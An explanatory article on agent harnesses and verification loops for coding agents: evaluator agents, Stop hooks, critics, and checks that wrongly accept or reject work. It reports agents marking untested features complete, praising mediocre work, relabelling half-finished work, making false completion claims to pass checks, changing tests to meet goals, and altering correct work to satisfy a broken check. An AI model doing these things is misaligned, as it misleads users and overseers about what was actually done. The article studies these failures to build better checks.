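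This list marks untouched work as unfinished by default. During a session, the agent can no longer conclude from a few working features that the project is complete, because the file still shows all the failing ones.

The agent changes the marks itself, however, and Claude often marked features as complete without testing them properly. It ran small tests of the code or sent requests to the server, but didn't notice that the feature failed when someone used it from start to finish. Browser tools helped a great deal, but they couldn't show the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that relied on those boxes had more bugs.

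The agent also had instructions to change only the pass marks and never to delete or rewrite a test. Even if 99% of the marks were correct, a list of 200 would contain about two wrong marks. The list can also leave out something the user wanted, because a model writes it.

ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary by a company that makes tools for AI developers, notes that Anthropic published no completion rates, bug rates or baseline comparison. The method directly addresses the observed failure, but Anthropic's post doesn't show how often it worked.

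### Planner, generator and evaluator

In the first harness, the agent that built the software also graded its own work. In a March 2026 post about the second harness, Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a person would find it mediocre. The second harness therefore used three agents.

The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It avoids technical detail, because a mistake in the detail could cause errors in everything built on it. The generator then writes the program one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.

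At the end of each sprint, the evaluator clicks through the running program in a browser and tests the server and the database. It grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed minimum, the sprint fails and the generator receives a description of the faults.

Before the generator writes any code for a sprint, it proposes what to build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two agents exchange files until they agree on what "done" will mean. For one sprint, which built the level editor of a game-making program, the agreement had 27 criteria.

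Agreeing in advance makes it harder for the generator to redefine the task afterwards, as Greenblatt's agent did when it called its half-finished conversion an "additive approach". But the generator and evaluator can still overlook the same requirement.

### A game maker with and without the harness

To compare the harness with a single agent, an Anthropic engineer asked both to build a program for making retro video games. The program had to include a level editor, an image editor, behaviours for characters and objects, and a mode for playing the resulting game. Both the harness and the single agent used Opus 4.5.

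The single agent's program looked about right when it opened. The engineer could create a character and place it in a level, but the character didn't respond to any input in play mode. The code connecting characters to the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen indicated where.

In the harness version, the engineer could move the character and play. The planner had expanded the request into 16 features, including sound and animation, over ten sprints. But the character overlapped a platform after landing on it, and an AI-generated level contained a wall too high to jump.

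The harness run cost more than 20 times as much as the single-agent run. It also had a planner, a much longer specification and many rounds of feedback, so the comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed. A better control would be to give a single agent the same specification and budget. Another would be to run 20 single-agent attempts for the same money, but someone would have to do the evaluator's job of playing all 20 games to find one that worked.

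Anthropic's evidence for this harness is a few builds judged by the engineer who made the harness. The same engineer had adjusted the evaluator until its verdicts matched their own. Anthropic doesn't report what the single agent wrote when it stopped, so the broken game is an example of unfinished work but not necessarily of a false success claim.

### Faults the evaluator excused or missed

In early runs, the evaluator found real problems but then concluded that they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious bugs. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts they disagreed with, and changed its instructions. Even then, it missed small layout faults and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

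Separating the evaluator from the generator therefore didn't remove the bias towards approval. Anthropic says the separation still helps because it is much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

The engineer then tried to simplify the harness. Cutting most of it at once made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing one part at a time. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which could build for over two hours without sprints, and the evaluator no longer had to run until the end of a build. For tasks that the model already handled well, the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator built programs with fewer features.

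The simplified harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator's first report praised the design but found that several central features were only for display. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no controls.

A second report listed more gaps. The record button switched on and off but captured no sound, and users couldn't split clips or resize them by dragging. This placeholder code, like the shop's cancel button, remained after a full round of corrections. With the final program, the engineer could compose a short piece of music by instructing a built-in agent. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator was of limited use in judging how the music sounded.

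### Using the program instead of reading about it

Reading a transcript would probably not have revealed the broken play mode. The single agent's record might have contained pages of plausible code and a confident ending, like the customer-service conversations that LLM judges misread. An evaluator that presses an arrow key gets new evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's description. Deciding whether the character moved also takes less judgment than deciding whether the game maker is finished.

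A controlled experiment in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this explanation. It tested 17 ways of getting coding agents to check their work, using seven models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per task. Without added checking, the agents solved 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table groups the designs by type and shows the range of average changes within each type, in percentage points.

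| Type of check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start to check the work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Same agent told to recheck or continue when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Separate critic that can run its own tests | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The critic was a cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus, that started with an empty context and couldn't change the work. The critic and the revisions it led to raised costs by at most 25%. Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish cost about 50% to 75% more, because the agent often went back over much of its work.

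In one task, the agent had to write a search pattern for dates in a log file. It tested the pattern and declared the task complete. The critic tested it on a line where the date came before the network address, found that the pattern missed the date, and sent back the example. The agent then fixed the pattern and passed the benchmark's tests.

Further reviews brought smaller gains. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy was 62.7% with one review by one critic, 65.6% with two successive reviews, and 66.1% with four. Four critics working separately did almost as well as four successive reviews, and their total cost was 19% lower.

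The experiment measured solved tasks and did not count false success claims. The researchers also chose many tasks that agents solved only some of the time, so the gains may be larger than they would be on ordinary work. Every critic could run tests, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from running them and how much from having a second model.

Seeing an agent's account of its work does not always make a critic do worse. In one comparison on Terminal-Bench, critics that saw the trajectory as well as the task and the agent's changes achieved gains of 8.4 to 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 to 6.9 for critics that saw only the task and the changes.

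The opposite happened on 18 visual tasks, such as playable games, where human raters compared versions made with and without a critic. The share of comparisons favouring the critic's version exceeded the share against it by 21.2 percentage points when the critic saw only the changes, and by 13.2 when it also saw the agent's trajectory. Requiring the critic to inspect the result visually raised these figures to 23.8 and 21.6, so seeing the trajectory may do less harm when the critic must also inspect the result.

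### Blocking the agent from stopping

A developer can add a check without building a three-agent harness. Claude Code's Stop hook runs whenever the agent finishes responding and can send it back to work with a reason. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, a hook can run a script, ask a language model for a verdict, or start a subagent that reads files and runs commands before deciding. The subagent version, which Anthropic calls experimental, is the closest to the evaluator in its March harness.

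A hook script has to end with exit code 2 to block an action. On most events, other error codes let the action go ahead. Many testing programs end with code 1 when a test fails, so a hook that passes on that code could let the agent stop with failing tests.

Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a simpler option. The user types "/goal" followed by a condition, such as all tests in a folder passing. After each turn, a small model reads the condition and the conversation and classifies the goal as met, not yet met, or impossible. If the goal is not yet met, the agent starts another turn with the model's reason as guidance.

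This evaluator can't open files or run anything, so it has the same basic limitation as the LLM judges that read customer-service transcripts. Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate, such as a test command ending without an error. The evaluator can then read a program's output instead of relying on the agent's opinion. The condition should also name anything that must stay the same, such as the other test files, or the agent could meet it by changing a test.

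For changes to a web page, Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) suggests instructions that forbid the agent from reporting success just because an edit went through. The agent has to open the page, click the new control, confirm the result, and look for new errors in the browser. If any step fails, it fixes the problem and restarts the checks. These instructions can prompt a real test, but the agent still runs the test and reports the result itself.

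The "Ralph Wiggum" method is cruder. A script or hook restarts the agent whenever it stops, typically with the same prompt, and the agent continues from the files it left behind. *The /goal command turns Claude Code into a worker + evaluator loop*, a forum post, describes "/goal" as a replacement for a plugin that ran such loops. Repeating the prompt can overcome a premature stop, but it doesn't show whether the program works unless something checks the outcome. The restarted agent may also break something that already worked.

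### Checks that nobody can pass

Suppose the goal is for all tests to pass, but one test needs a password that the agent doesn't have. The agent can keep trying, change the test, or report that it is stuck. If the harness accepts only a passing result, it treats an honest report of failure as another failed attempt. Training that rewards only success has the same flaw. An agent may also get past such a check by making a false statement, as Greenblatt's agent sometimes did when it had to confirm in writing that it had finished.

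A loop therefore needs another way to end. The "impossible" verdict provides one, and *Loop engineering* suggests adding a limit, such as "stop after 5 tries". Claude Code also overrides a Stop hook that has blocked the agent eight times in a row without a tool call in between. That won't stop an agent that keeps running the same failing test, because each run is a tool call. To prevent endless runs, an older version of Anthropic's documentation told developers to have their hooks check whether the agent had already been sent back.

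### Checks that accept bad work

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined checks in their own catalogue of agent loops and found 47 that broken work could pass. Some of these checks passed even when the thing they were supposed to check was missing. For example, a check that a report contains no errors will pass if the agent deletes the report.

One check was meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched only for the names of law reports on its list, so it never examined invented cases attributed to other reports.

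The repaired checks rejected all 209 pieces of work that the researchers had deliberately damaged to test them. But the repairs had been based on the same kinds of damage. When the researchers introduced new kinds, the checks accepted 23.3% of the damaged work. That rate applies only to one small team's checks, but it shows that a perfect score can be misleading when checks are tested on the kinds of damage they were repaired to catch.

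Repeated attempts make a weak check weaker. If it accepts a bad attempt with probability α, and the agent submits n different bad attempts whose chances are independent, then

*P(at least one accepted) = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ*

If the evaluator has a 23.3% chance of accepting bad work on each attempt (α = 0.233), bad work has a 55% chance of being accepted within three attempts. This assumes that the verdicts are independent, which they aren't when the evaluator is a program and the agent resubmits identical work, because the program returns the same result each time.

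Adding an LLM judge can help if the harness requires approval from both the judge and the program. Bad work then has to pass both checks, so the harness can't accept more of it than the program would alone. But the judge may reject good work, which sends the agent back to change something that was already correct.

### Checks that reject good work

In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) compared checking an agent's work with simply asking the agent to finish. They interrupted agents partway through 22 web tasks, mostly in copies of workplace services such as Slack, and continued each run in several ways. In the control, the harness twice asked the agent to finish the original request and preserve completed work, without checking anything. In the other two versions, the work was checked by either a program or an LLM judge with access to the service's records. The table shows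 how many of the 22 tasks ended with a correct result that the harness accepted.

| How the run continued | DeepSeek Flash | DeepSeek Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to continue, without a check | 20 | 22 |
| Program as the check | 17 | 16 |
| LLM judge as the check | 20 | 21 |

The control did at least as well as both kinds of check. This isn't strong evidence against checks for premature stops, because the researchers had interrupted these agents before they chose to finish. Many of them needed only a request to continue. The checks also gave only a general rejection, while Anthropic's evaluator described specific faults.

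The researchers also tested runs in which the agents had finished by themselves. Of these 44 results, 42 were already correct, but the program checks accepted only 33 of the correct ones. A language model had written the checks for an earlier version of each task's data, and some contained details that were no longer true.

In one run, the agent correctly assigned work to the current "Backend" team, but the program still checked for the old team and rejected the result without an explanation. The agent then moved two items to the old team, and the program accepted the incorrect result.

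The quality of the check made a large difference. In 33 of the 44 pairings of a checking program with an agent's run, the program made no errors on a separate set of correct and incorrect results. The agent's work ended correctly from both the interrupted point and its own ending in 32 of those 33 pairings, but in only one of the other 11.

An agent can damage finished work even when a request for more testing is valid. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one agent had to set up a system that published web pages from code. When the harness prompted it to recheck its work, the agent published test content and failed the task because it left that content in place.

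Coding agents already do a lot of work after reaching a correct solution. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured when agents first produced a correct patch in runs that ended successfully. In its main tests, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after that point. The agents mostly spent these steps on checking and exploring, but later edits sometimes broke the fix.

The engineer behind Anthropic's March harness saw something similar in an earlier experiment on web design, with 5 to 15 rounds of feedback per page. Later versions were generally better, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the final one. A harness that saves every version can return to an earlier one if more work makes the result worse.
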